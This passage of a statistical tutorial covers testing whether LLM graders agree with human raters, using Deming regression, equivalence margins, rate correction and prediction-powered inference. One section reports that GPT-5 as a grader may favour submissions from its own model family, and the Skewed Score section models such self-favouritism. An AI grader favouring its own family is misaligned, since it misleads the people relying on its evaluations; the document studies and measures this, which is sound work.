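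When the same three raters score every item, their average severity shifts all the human scores equally, so resampling items or prompts doesn't capture the uncertainty it adds. In the earlier example, that shift had a variance of 0.7²/3 = 0.163. The first line in the previous section came from a grader that scored 0.6 points above the human average. The variance of that mean difference was 0.015, which gave a D² of 25.4. If the human scores came from three such raters and we wanted to compare the grader with the whole population of raters, the variance would rise to 0.178 and D² would fall to about 3.5 (p = 0.18). The study would still show that the grader scores higher than these three raters, but not that it scores higher than raters in general.

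Resampling three raters estimates this variance poorly, because the estimate is on average only two thirds of the right value and three raters are too few to show how much a population varies. Resampling works well enough with a larger panel. If each rater scores a separate block of items, the bootstrap should draw raters and take all their items. In a rotating panel, where raters' items overlap, we can run the jackknife twice, leaving out one prompt at a time and then one rater at a time, and add the two covariances. The sum counts some of the random error twice, so it tends to overstate the uncertainty.

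### The procedure in a plant study

Moreno‐Echeverry, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Temperature Dependence of the Photorespiratory CO2 Compensation Point (Γ*)*, used most of this procedure to compare two ways of analysing the same measurements. Both estimate the carbon dioxide concentration at which a leaf's uptake through photosynthesis equals its loss through photorespiration. The conventional analysis fits straight lines to gas measurements, and the newer one fits curves from a model of photosynthesis. They applied both to 56 data sets from sunflower leaves and fitted a Deming regression. They then resampled the pairs 10,000 times for confidence intervals and tested intercept and slope together with a Wald test, the kind of joint test described here.

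The line was

curve-based estimate = 16.54 + 0.757 × conventional estimate

The interval for the intercept excluded 0, the interval for the slope included 1, and the joint test rejected identity (p < 0.001). As in Pioda's simulations, most of the evidence against identity came from the average difference between the methods. The curve-based estimates were 9.91 units higher on average (95% interval 7.10 to 13.75), and based on the reported effect size, this difference alone contributes about 35 to the joint statistic. For a second quantity, the rate at which leaves release carbon dioxide in light, the slope was 0.843, and both separate intervals and the joint test rejected identity.

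The slopes are less certain than the rejections of the joint null hypothesis. The conventional estimates were far more scattered than the curve-based ones, so λ, the ratio of the conventional to the curve-based error variance, should be well above 1, but the description of the regression doesn't give its value. If the regression used the common default of 1, both slopes would be too low. The two analyses also share the same gas measurements, so their errors may be correlated. If several data sets came from one leaf at different temperatures, the bootstrap should have resampled whole leaves instead of individual data sets.

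### Software

In R, *mcreg* from the mcr package fits Deming lines and offers jackknife, percentile, studentized and BCa intervals, with 999 resamples by default. Its default method is Passing-Bablok regression, so users have to specify Deming. *mcrPioda* (Pioda, Potapov and colleagues, 2024) extends mcr with M-Deming and MM-Deming regression. It is designed for data without repeated measurements, and its resampling function, *mc.bootstrap*, takes the error ratio λ as a fixed input instead of re-estimating it. *ppwdeming* (Hawkins, 2026) provides the precision-profile fit for errors that change along the scale.

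SimplyAgree can estimate λ from repeated measurements, and its joint test needs no extra programming. The version matters, however. In version 0.3.0, SimplyAgree's *joint_test* (2026) combines a jackknife covariance with the chi-squared cut-off, which rejects too often in small studies. That version also made the bootstrap standard errors for Passing-Bablok regression four to five times too small, which accounts for most of the implausible joint statistic of 816 in the previous section. The newer version uses a test by Sadler as its default for Deming lines. It compares the scatter around the identity line with the scatter around the fitted line:

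F = [(S₁ − S₀)/2] / [S₀/(n − 2)]

S₀ is the sum of (grader score − intercept − slope × human score)² / (1 + λ × slope²) for the fitted line, and S₁ is the same sum for the identity line. The test doesn't require a covariance and works well on assay data with few samples. But it assumes unrelated items and, in this unweighted form, constant error variances. It also omits a part of the slope's uncertainty that is negligible for assays but larger for noisy ratings. In the running example, this overstates the evidence from the slope by about 8%, and by a third if the true scores have a variance of only 1.

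For a study with grouped items and a λ estimated from repeated ratings, the safest option is a short script that follows the five steps above but draws prompts instead of items. The formulas for the Deming and method-of-moments lines are simple enough for a spreadsheet. Running the script on a simulated unbiased grader will show whether the script's error rate is close to 5%.

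## Deciding whether the grader is close enough

Even when computed correctly, the joint test shows only whether the data are compatible with the identity line. Someone who wants to use the grader needs to know whether its bias is small enough to ignore. A large study can reject the identity line when the bias is negligible, and a small study can fail to reject it when the bias is too large to ignore.

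### Why a non-significant result isn't agreement

Laboratories usually treat two methods as equivalent when the confidence interval for the intercept contains 0 and the one for the slope contains 1, a rule that SAS (2022) repeats in an article on Passing-Bablok regression. Under this rule, or a joint test used the same way, a grader can pass because the data are too few or too noisy to show that it differs from the human raters. With 20 items from the running example, the joint test would fail to reject grader B almost half the time. With 40 items, it would fail nearly as often if the error variance of the human scores were 3 instead of 1. A researcher who hopes the grader will pass therefore has a reason to collect few items and use noisy raters.

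Silveira and colleagues assume full equivalence when none of their tests rejects it. They therefore call two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out "strictly equivalent", using data from 17 people. In a grader study with 17 items like those in the running example, an estimated slope of exactly 1 would have a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 1.33, which includes grader B's slope of 0.7.

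They also quote the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland, who called the comparison of methods "an estimation problem" in which statistical significance is irrelevant. Silveira and colleagues disagree because they think comparisons need proper confidence intervals. But confidence intervals are a form of estimation, so the two positions are closer than they seem. It is a mistake to check only whether an interval contains the ideal value and ignore the other values in it.

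In large studies, by contrast, the joint test can reject a grader for an error that would affect few evaluations. With 2,500 items, a grader that scores everything 0.1 points too high would fail the test more than 95% of the time.

### A nearly perfect line with a tiny p-value

The example from Caldwell with a joint statistic of 816 is an extreme case of a line that is close to identity but fails the joint test. The Passing-Bablok line has a slope of 0.994 and an intercept of 0.096, so it stays within 0.5 of identity across the measured range of about 14 to 99. The test still rejects identity, with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

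The bootstrap standard errors are far too small. They are 0.090 for the intercept and 0.0013 for the slope, while the ordinary formula gives 0.391 and 0.0059, and neither interval from the ordinary formula excludes the ideal value. The package's changelog on R-universe, a site that distributes R software, confirms that the bootstrap standard errors in that version were four to five times too small. Correcting them by that factor would reduce the joint statistic from 816 to between 33 and 51, but the p-value would still be below one in ten million.

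The source code, *Passing-Bablok Regression for Method Comparison*, suggests that the resampling also went wrong. The program moves each point to either 0.38 or 2.62 times its original distance from the fitted line instead of redrawing the pairs, so no point ever crosses the line. About half the points always stay above it and half below, so the height of the line at the centre of the data barely changes between resamples. The joint test is then calculated as if that height were known almost exactly.

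The data contain little evidence of a difference. The second measurement is 0.23 lower on average, with a standard error of 0.41, and a paired t-test gives p = 0.58. One pair that differs by 10 accounts for much of the scatter. A sign test, which ignores the size of the differences, gives p = 0.06.

With about 750 similar pairs, a correct joint test would also have a 90% chance of rejecting this line if the true line were the fitted one. The p-value would then be right, but the line would still be within 0.5 of identity, and whether that matters depends on what the measurements are for. Similarly, when Hawkins and Kraker simulated their own method, the slope averaged 1.004 when the true value was 1. They called this difference practically inconsequential, although it was almost eight standard errors.

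### Estimating the bias at a decision level

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The study assumes that the grader is too biased until the data show otherwise:

1. Before seeing the data, choose the decision levels and an equivalence margin for each.
2. Estimate the grader's bias at each decision level, with a 90% confidence interval.
3. Accept the grader only if every interval lies entirely inside its margin.

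For a fitted line with intercept a and slope b, the bias at a true score of t is

bias = a + (b − 1) × t

and its variance is

variance = variance of a + t² × variance of b + 2t × covariance of a and b

The last two sections explain how to estimate these variances and the covariance. With a bootstrap, an analyst can skip the second formula, calculate the bias in each resample and take the 5th and 95th percentiles.

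At a threshold of 8, grader B's bias is 1.5 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.9, so an output that humans would score 8 gets 7.1 on average. In a study with 100 items, the intercept has a variance of about 0.0796, the slope 0.00279, and their covariance is −0.0139. The variance of the bias is

0.0796 + 64 × 0.00279 − 16 × 0.0139 ≈ 0.035

which gives a standard error of 0.19 and a 90% interval from −1.21 to −0.59. Leaving out the covariance would raise the standard error to 0.51. The interval would then run from −1.7 to almost 0, and the study would seem to say very little.

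The next table compares the joint test with the equivalence test for a margin of 0.5. We assume each study's estimates equal the true values.

| Grader | Items | Joint test at 5% | Bias at 8 (90% interval) | Equivalence decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | Doesn't reject identity | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.2) | Undecided |
| B | 100 | Rejects identity | −0.9 (−1.2 to −0.6) | Too biased |
| A | 20 | Doesn't reject identity | 0 (−0.9 to 0.9) | Undecided |
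| A | 100 | Doesn't reject identity | 0 (−0.4 to 0.4) | Accept |
| 0.1 too high everywhere | 2,500 | Rejects identity | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) | Accept |

With 20 items, no grader could pass the equivalence test, because the interval is wider than the margins. An undecided result means the study needs more data, and the grader shouldn't be used until then.

### Why the interval is 90%

The procedure comes from the approval of generic drugs. Pallmann and Jaki's *Simultaneous confidence regions for multivariate bioequivalence* explains that the standard method is to run two one-sided tests. For a grader with a margin of 0.5, the first tests the hypothesis that the bias is −0.5 or lower, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is 0.5 or higher. The grader passes if both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level. An unacceptable grader has at most a 5% chance of passing, because one of the two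 hypotheses is true and the grader passes only if that one is wrongly rejected. Requiring a 90% interval to lie inside the margins gives the same decision, because the interval leaves out 5% on each side. Using a 95% interval would lower the level of the test to 2.5%.

Pallmann and Jaki's example is a study of 24 volunteers who took two versions of the drug ticlopidine. The peak concentration in the blood was 9% lower with the new version, and the 90% interval for the ratio of new to old ran from 0.813 to 1.019. This interval lies within the range regulators typically accept, 0.80 to 1.25, so the new version passed on this measure despite the apparent difference.

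### Choosing a margin and a sample size

Drug regulators set a standard margin, but no equivalent convention exists for graders, so the margin has to be based on how much a bias would change the evaluation's result. Suppose the result is the share of outputs scoring 8 or more, which is 7.9% for Grader A in the running example. A constant bias of 0.5 would raise that share to 11.9%, and −0.5 would lower it to 4.9%. If that range is too wide, a margin of 0.25 narrows it to 6.3% to 9.7%.

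The margin can be wider on one side than the other. If missing a severe output is worse than raising a false alarm, a range from −0.25 to 0.5 makes more sense.

Narrower margins require more items. With 100 items and a margin of 0.5, grader A would pass only about 41% of the time even though it is unbiased, because the estimate has to be close to zero. Raising the pass rate to 90% takes about 225 items at that margin and about 900 at a margin of 0.25.

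Scoring more items won't help if there are too few raters. In the earlier example, differences in severity among the three raters added 0.163 to the variance of the human average. If the target is the whole population of raters, this variance alone makes the 90% interval extend at least 0.66 on each side of the estimate, so no grader could pass with a margin of 0.5. For an unbiased grader to have a 90% chance of passing, the study would need at least 22 raters, however many items they scored.

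The interval can also mislead if the line is wrong. With the item-specific disagreement described earlier, a Deming line that takes λ from reruns gives grader B a slope of 0.90 instead of 0.70. The grader's estimated bias at 8 is then −0.3 instead of −0.9, and a large enough study would accept it. The case for the method-of-moments line is therefore stronger here than in a test of identity, because a biased line can lead an equivalence test to approve, with high confidence, a grader that isn't close enough.

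### The vitamin D comparison

Laboratories already estimate bias at decision levels. For example, MedCalc's *Passing-Bablok regression* describes an option that calculates the expected bias at chosen decision levels, following CLSI's 2018 guideline.

In the vitamin D comparison by Hawkins and Kraker, the new assay reads about 9.3 ng/mL at 12 ng/mL, with a 95% interval from 8.46 to 10.15. The shortfall is therefore 1.9 to 3.5 ng/mL, or 15% to 30%.

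Their refits with λ set to 1 and 25 gave predictions of 9.91 (interval 9.05 to 10.77) and 9.42 (8.65 to 10.19). All three intervals end at least 1.2, or 10%, below 12, so a laboratory with a 10% margin would reject the new assay at this level whichever fit it used. At 30 ng/mL, the other common decision level they mention, the first fitted line predicts a value only 0.8 too low, so the assay could be acceptable for clinical decisions at that level but not at 12.

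### Showing that both parameters are acceptable

If a grader's scores matter over a range, such as from 2 to 8, checking the bias at the two ends is enough. The bias changes linearly with the score, so if it is within the margin at both ends, it is within the margin everywhere between them. The two tests don't need a correction for multiple testing, because the grader has to pass both.

Under these limits, the acceptable pairs of intercept and slope form a slanted parallelogram. With a margin of 0.5 at both ends, an intercept of −0.83 with a slope of 1.17 is acceptable, because the bias is −0.5 at 2 and 0.5 at 8. An intercept of 0.30 with a slope of 1.06 is not, because the bias at 8 is 0.78, even though both values are closer to the ideal of 0 and 1. Separate margins for the intercept and the slope would give the wrong result for such pairs.

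*Visualizing uncertainty in a two-dimensional estimate using confidence and comparison regions* (Eckert and Vach, 2023) describes a way to test whether both parameters lie in an acceptable set. The set must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a parallelogram. An analyst draws an ellipse around the estimates and accepts if the whole ellipse fits inside the set. For a 5% test, the ellipse contains every pair whose joint statistic is below 2.71, compared with 5.99 for the 95% confidence ellipse. Its confidence level is only 74.2%, but that is strict enough because the ellipse extends 1.645 standard errors in every direction, as a 90% interval does. It therefore gives the same decision as the intervals at 2 and 8.

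Requiring the 95% ellipse to fit inside the acceptable set would be much stricter than intended. An unacceptable grader near one edge of the set would pass only about 0.7% of the time instead of 5%, and good graders would fail more often. Pallmann and Jaki found that even a 90% ellipse has an error rate below 2% with two parameters.

The same check can be made on a plot of the scores, using the curved band from Francq and Govaerts narrowed from 2.45 to 1.645 standard errors on either side of the fitted line. The grader passes if the band stays within 0.5 points of the identity line for scores from 2 to 8.

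### When the bias depends on the model

A grader can pass all of these checks and still be biased toward one of the models it evaluates. Suppose half the items come from model X and half from model Y, and their true scores have the same distribution. The grader scores X's outputs 0.4 points too high and Y's outputs 0.4 points too low. Over all the items, its average error is zero and its slope is 1. The bias adds only a little scatter, raising the variance around the line from 1.5 to 1.66. But in a comparison of the two models, X would appear to be 0.8 points ahead when they are equal.

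If X's true scores are also higher, some of the grader's bias towards X appears in the slope. With averages of 6 for X and 4 for Y, the pooled slope would be 1.08, and the grader would seem to exaggerate differences between all items.

A study can check for this by subtracting the human score from the grader's score for each item and comparing the average difference between models. With 50 items per model, the comparison has a standard error of about 0.24. An unbiased grader needs about 360 items per model to have a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.3, which is more than many studies use in total. Having both models answer the same prompts can reduce that number, because any grader error that affects both answers equally cancels out.

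A difference between models isn't always favouritism, however. Grader B scores every model by the same rule, but its compression shrinks the gap between a dangerous model and a milder one. Separating favouritism from compression requires comparing models at the same true score. Ordinary regression on the human score with a term for each model doesn't do this, because error in the human scores flattens the slope and the model terms pick up part of the real difference. If model X averages 6 and model Y averages 4, such a regression would find that grader A favours X by 0.4 points, even though grader A is unbiased. Correcting the slope for error in the human scores removes this false result.

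*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested for differences of this kind. Its 162 participants worked with GPT or Claude models on images, messages to a recruiter and humorous acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5. For each task, three people scored 54 submissions without knowing which model had helped produce them.

| Model family | GPT-5's average | Human average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
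| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.16 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 0.15, presumably because of rounding.) The human raters put the GPT submissions 0.12 points ahead, and GPT-5 put them 0.29 points ahead, so the grader more than doubled the gap.

The difference in bias was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). That p-value implies a 90% interval from about 0.02 to 0.34. The study therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5 favours its own family, but it also can't rule out a bias large enough to explain the whole measured gap between the families. GPT-5's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.18 for GPT submissions and 0.48 for Claude submissions, but the samples are too small to show that the two correlations differ.

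The possible bias hardly matters for the paper's main question, how descriptions of a model affect its users, because participants saw each kind of description equally often with both model families. Adding a term for the family left the relevant estimates unchanged to four decimal places. However, the grader would be a poor choice for deciding which family does better work.

### The Skewed Score framework

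Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose estimating such effects as part of the evaluation itself. Their framework, called Skewed Score, fits a regression to all the scores from humans and graders together. In its simplest form for this problem, the equation is

hidden score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

This is an ordered logistic regression. Like the ordinal models described earlier, it uses estimated cut-points to convert the hidden score into rubric scores. The grader effect shows whether a rater is lenient or harsh in general, and the model effect shows which model's outputs score higher. The grader-by-model effect is what remains, such as extra leniency towards one model. To measure a grader's favouritism relative to humans, an analyst can calculate

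(grader's effect for X − grader's effect for Y) − (humans' effect for X − humans' effect for Y)

using the grader-by-model effects. Since the cut-points allow for a top score, a ceiling is less likely to create false favouritism than in a comparison of raw averages.

The paper demonstrates the method on simulated scores, so its results show what the analysis can detect but aren't evidence about real graders. In one example, a human and two graders score two models, and each grader comes from the same family as one of the models. The estimates suggest both graders favour their own family, but the uncertainty ranges partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say they would need more data to be sure. Other versions add effects for individual items or response length. With several humans and several graders, the framework can also estimate how the two groups differ on average and how much the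 members of each group vary.

The framework's version of an equivalence margin is called a region of practical equivalence. Dubois and colleagues mention a common default of −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale and accept the grader if the whole uncertainty range for its effect lies inside that region. But their coding makes the effect half the gap between grader and human, so the default allows a gap of up to 0.36. A gap in log-odds is also hard to relate to a decision. Dubois and colleagues suggest simulating scores from the fitted model to see how many points an effect amounts to. This would also be a good way to set the margin.

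Grader B could pass this check even though it compresses scores. The basic equation gives all raters the same cut-points, so it has no term for compression, and grader B's overall effect would be close to zero. If the analysis includes grader-by-item effects, the compression would appear as positive effects for mild items and negative effects for severe ones. Giving each rater separate cut-points would estimate the compression more directly. An evaluation that both compares models and counts outputs above a threshold therefore needs the model terms from this framework and an estimate of the bias at the threshold.

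## Pass-or-fail labels and graders that fail the test

Many safety evaluations record only whether each output is harmful, and report the share of outputs that are. A grader can then err by flagging a harmless output (a false positive) or missing a harmful one (a false negative). Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it clears.

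### Why pass-or-fail graders miss the identity line

The flagged outputs are the harmful ones that the grader catches plus the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives a straight line:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

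The intercept is the false positive rate, and statisticians call the slope Youden's J. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a grader with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%. Its measured rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × true rate, which is correct only when the true rate is 75%. If new training cut a model's harmful outputs from 10% to 5%, the measured rate would fall from 36% to 33%.

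With pass-or-fail labels, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 only if the grader makes no errors. On a 0–10 scale, a noisy grader can still lie on the identity line, because its errors go in both directions and cancel. With two labels, an error on a harmless output can only raise the number of outputs labeled harmful, and an error on a harmful output can only lower it. Grader A from the running example is unbiased on the full scale. But if we call an output harmful when its score is 7 or more, Grader A flags 83% of the truly harmful outputs and 5% of the others, so its line is 0.05 + 0.78 × true rate. A single human rater's line would also differ from the identity line. With enough items, a test of identity would reject every real grader, so it is more useful to estimate the two error rates and correct for them.

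### Correcting the rate

Solving the line for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the grader above flags 36% of outputs, the corrected rate is (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates, under the assumption that the grader does better than random guessing, which means a slope above zero.

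The error rates have to come from outputs that humans have also labelled. Let p be the reported rate among n outputs and θ the corrected rate. Let f be the false positive rate among m₀ harmless outputs and s the sensitivity among m₁ harmful ones. Lee and colleagues use the approximation

variance of θ ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Each term in the square brackets is the sampling variance of one estimated rate. The weights (1 − θ)² and θ² appear because false positives arise only among harmless outputs and misses only among harmful ones. Dividing by the squared slope makes all three terms larger. For a 95% interval in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to those behind the reported rate. They also shift the interval's centre slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1.

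Suppose the grader flags 360 of 1,000 outputs, and its error rates are estimated from 100 harmless and 100 harmful outputs. The interval for the true rate then runs from 0% to 23%, and almost 90% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels suggests using about 151 harmless and 49 harmful outputs instead, which only lowers the upper limit to 22%. They also say that about 200 equally divided labels give this grader an interval narrower than 10 percentage points when it flags 30% of outputs. Their published code gives a width of 13 points, and getting below 10 takes closer to 400 labels.

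The corrected intervals are reliable when the error rates are stable. In 10,000 simulated studies at each of 21 true rates, they contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except near the crossing point. Lee and colleagues also estimated six chatbots' win rates from human votes on the website Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The corrected intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

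### When human labels alone are better

The same human labels could instead go directly to a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, with no grader involved. Lee and colleagues work out which option is more precise when the grader can score unlimited outputs and its sensitivity and specificity both equal q. The correction has the lower variance if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

The grader therefore needs a q of at least 85% even in the easiest case, where half of the outputs are harmful. With a q of 90%, the correction is better for true rates between 17% and 83%. Safety evaluations often measure much rarer harms. The required q rises to about 96% at a true rate of 5%, and to 99% at a true rate of 1%. In an ICML 2026 poster, Lee and colleagues report that none of the graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although the stronger ones came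 closer.

### Reusing error rates on a new model

The correction is useful because researchers can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them, as long as only the share of harmful outputs changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the correction with its own method, which learns to predict human labels from grader scores. When the share of positive labels differed between the human-labelled data and the new data, the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the average bias of the paper's own method reached 0.14.

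But a grader's error rates can also change with the model, and dividing by the slope magnifies any change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The grader, Mistral Large, had a slope of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In the grader's raw labels, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

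Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using a shared correction for both models, but one that includes zero isn't enough to justify it. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind when the models were practically tied.

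This check can also fail in another way with Grader A. Suppose it scores a more dangerous model whose outputs have an average true score of 7, so that half of them are harmful. A smaller share of the harmful outputs lies just above the threshold, and a larger share of the harmless ones lies just below it. Grader A's sensitivity rises from 83% to 89% and its false positive rate from 5% to 11%, so J stays at 0.78. Its raw rate of 50% is correct, but correcting it with the old error rates gives 58%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the change.

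Moving a grader to a different kind of task is riskier still. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) scored safety graders with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful. The graders' F1 scores did not correlate significantly between the three safety datasets. Claude 3.5 Haiku was among the worst graders on multilingual prompts but the best on a set of novel ones.

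### Graders that approve almost everything

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, studied graders with a very flat line. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty student programs, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. The graders typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. At exactly those rates, with "valid" as the positive label, the line is

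reported rate = 0.75 + 0.21 × true rate

Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found that 86.5% to 95.4% of it was valid, depending on the model. The line reduces that 8.9-point gap to less than 2 points.

A majority vote helps little when most of the graders make the same mistake. The worst single grader was off by 17.6 points on one model's rate, and a majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because many verdicts were missing. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four graders labeled it invalid reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

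Jain and colleagues then fitted the line above to all 196 combinations of grader and model at once. Their regression estimates each model's true rate and each grader's two error rates, and penalises estimates that differ from the available human labels. Without human labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 points. With complete labels for five models, it was off by 1.2 points on average for the sixth.

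That last figure looks better than it is because the human rates were so similar. Predicting the sixth model's human rate as the average of the other five, without using the graders, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology comparison.

### Stretching graded scores

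The same kind of correction works for scores on a scale. Grader B gives 1.5 + 0.7 × true score on average, so inverting the line turns a score of y into

corrected score = (y − 1.5) / 0.7

An output that grader B scores 7.8 gets a corrected score of 9. If a new model's outputs average 7, grader B's average is 6.4 and the corrected average is 7, provided the same line still applies to the new model's outputs.

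The correction also enlarges the random errors. Grader B's error variance rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7² = 1.02, about the same as a single human rater's. This extra noise averages out when we compute a mean score, but it still distorts the share of outputs above a cutoff. In the running example, the true share of outputs scoring 7 or more is 16%, but Grader B's raw scores give 10% and its corrected scores give 19%. Correction can also push scores near the ends off the scale. A 10 becomes 12.1, for example, and trimming such scores to 10 brings back some of the bias.

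The line has to allow for error in the human ratings, such as the method-of-moments line. Ordinary regression gives grader B a slope of 0.56 and an intercept of 2.2, and inverting that line would turn the 7.8 into 10.

Alternatively, we can fit a line that predicts human scores from grader B's scores. For outputs like those in the study, this is more accurate item by item, with a typical error of 0.90 points from the true score instead of 1.01, because it pulls uncertain scores towards the study's average of 5. But the same pull means it would predict an average of 6.6 instead of 7 for the more dangerous model. Predicting human scores is therefore better for sorting individual outputs from the same source, and inverting the line is better for a model whose outputs may be more or less harmful than those in the study.

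Neither version is reliable if the relationship between grader and human scores is different for the new model. If grader B scored the new model's outputs 0.4 points higher than the line implies, inverting the line would make the corrected average 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 points too high. We would need human ratings of some of those outputs to detect this error.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses such ratings to measure the grader's bias afresh in each evaluation. To estimate a model's average harm score:

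1. Have the grader score all of the model's outputs.
2. Draw a random sample of those outputs and have humans rate them.
3. Within the sample, subtract the grader's average from the human average.
4. Add this difference to the grader's average over all the outputs.

Suppose grader B scores 1,000 outputs from the more dangerous model and averages 6.40. On 50 random outputs, the human average is 7.20 and grader B's is 6.55, a difference of 0.65. The corrected estimate of the human average is 6.40 + 0.65 = 7.05. Its standard error is about 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the average of the 50 human ratings alone.

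The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the grader makes, because the sample measures the average error on the same outputs being evaluated. It doesn't require a fitted line or an estimate of λ. Random error in the human ratings widens the interval but doesn't bias the result. But the sample has to be random. If people rate only the outputs that the grader flagged, the difference in step 3 doesn't include the ones it missed.

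A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight w:

estimate = human average in the sample + w × (grader's average over all outputs − grader's average in the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting w = 0 gives an estimate that uses only the human ratings. The software sets w to minimise the variance, so in large samples a poor grader can't make the estimate less precise than one based on human ratings alone.

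For pass-or-fail labels, harmful outputs count as 1 and harmless ones as 0, and the steps stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the rate correction in large samples. The next table uses its formulas to give standard errors, in percentage points, for a true rate of 10% with 200 randomly chosen human-labelled outputs and 1,000 others.

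| Method | 30% false positives, 10% missed | 5% false positives, 5% missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Rate correction | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| PPI | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| PPI++ | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The first grader adds almost no information to the human labels, and both the rate correction and ordinary PPI make the estimate worse. The second grader helps when used with PPI++, which makes the 200 labels about as informative as 400 would be without the grader.

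### What evalstats adds

The evalstats software builds PPI into nine standard hypothesis tests, including t-tests and rank tests. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/total outputs)]

For tests that compare averages, ρ is the correlation between grader and human scores. With 50 human labels and 1,000 outputs, grader B (ρ² = 0.64) gives an estimate as precise as 127 human labels would give alone, and grader A (ρ² = 0.71) gives one as precise as 154 would. Grader B's compression hardly matters, because PPI removes the average bias and the precision depends on the correlation.

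In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 outputs, a grader with a ρ² of 0.4 made the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels, and a grader with a ρ² of 0.6 made them as informative as about 2.3 times as many. Graders with a ρ² below 0.2 helped little. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, on outputs not used to tune the grader.

Arawjo also advises correcting the scores even when agreement looks good. In simulations on 1–5 scales, tests on raw grader scores gave the most false positives when the weighted kappa or the intraclass correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90. A plausible reason is that a precise grader with a small bias produces a difference consistent enough to be statistically significant.

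In a demonstration with real data, six language models scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics. The models' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The models' raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), but trained raters' scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). Correcting the models' scores with 30 human-scored essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random samples of essays, and only 3.7% of the samples would have led to a false finding.

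Rare harms are a problem for samples this small. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none. The grader might then agree with the humans on all 30, and PPI would treat it as perfect. As a stopgap for such cases, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition, one false positive and one false negative. This widens the interval without changing the estimated bias, but it can't replace harmful examples.

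### Modelling the reasons for disagreement

PPI corrects an average without showing why the grader and the humans disagree. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* presents a model called Bridge that estimates some of the reasons. It assumes that each output has a hidden human score and that

grader's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ × features of the output

The features can include length, tone or formatting. The humans and the grader each have their own cut-points for turning a hidden score into a rating. Bridge estimates the grader's hidden score from the probability that the grader assigns to each possible rating. These probabilities come either directly from the language model or from repeated runs. Bridge then fits the human ratings to the hidden scores and inverts the equation, much as we inverted grader B's line.

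The study tested Bridge with six graders on two benchmarks, using between 20 and 320 human labels. Even without features, its predictions of human ratings were on average more accurate and better calibrated than the graders' raw ratings. The version with features showed that all six graders rated longer answers lower than humans did, after allowing for the hidden human score. Other studies have found that graders favour long answers. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that it compared individual answers, while earlier work compared whole systems.

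These feature effects are associations, and they depend on the model being right. If length is correlated with a quality that humans value but the features omit, the disagreement will appear in Bridge as an effect of length.

### What each correction assumes

| Method | Human labels it needs | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Rate correction | Harmful and harmless outputs, possibly from an earlier study | The same sensitivity and specificity on the new outputs |
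| Inverted line | An earlier study with repeated human ratings | The same intercept and slope |
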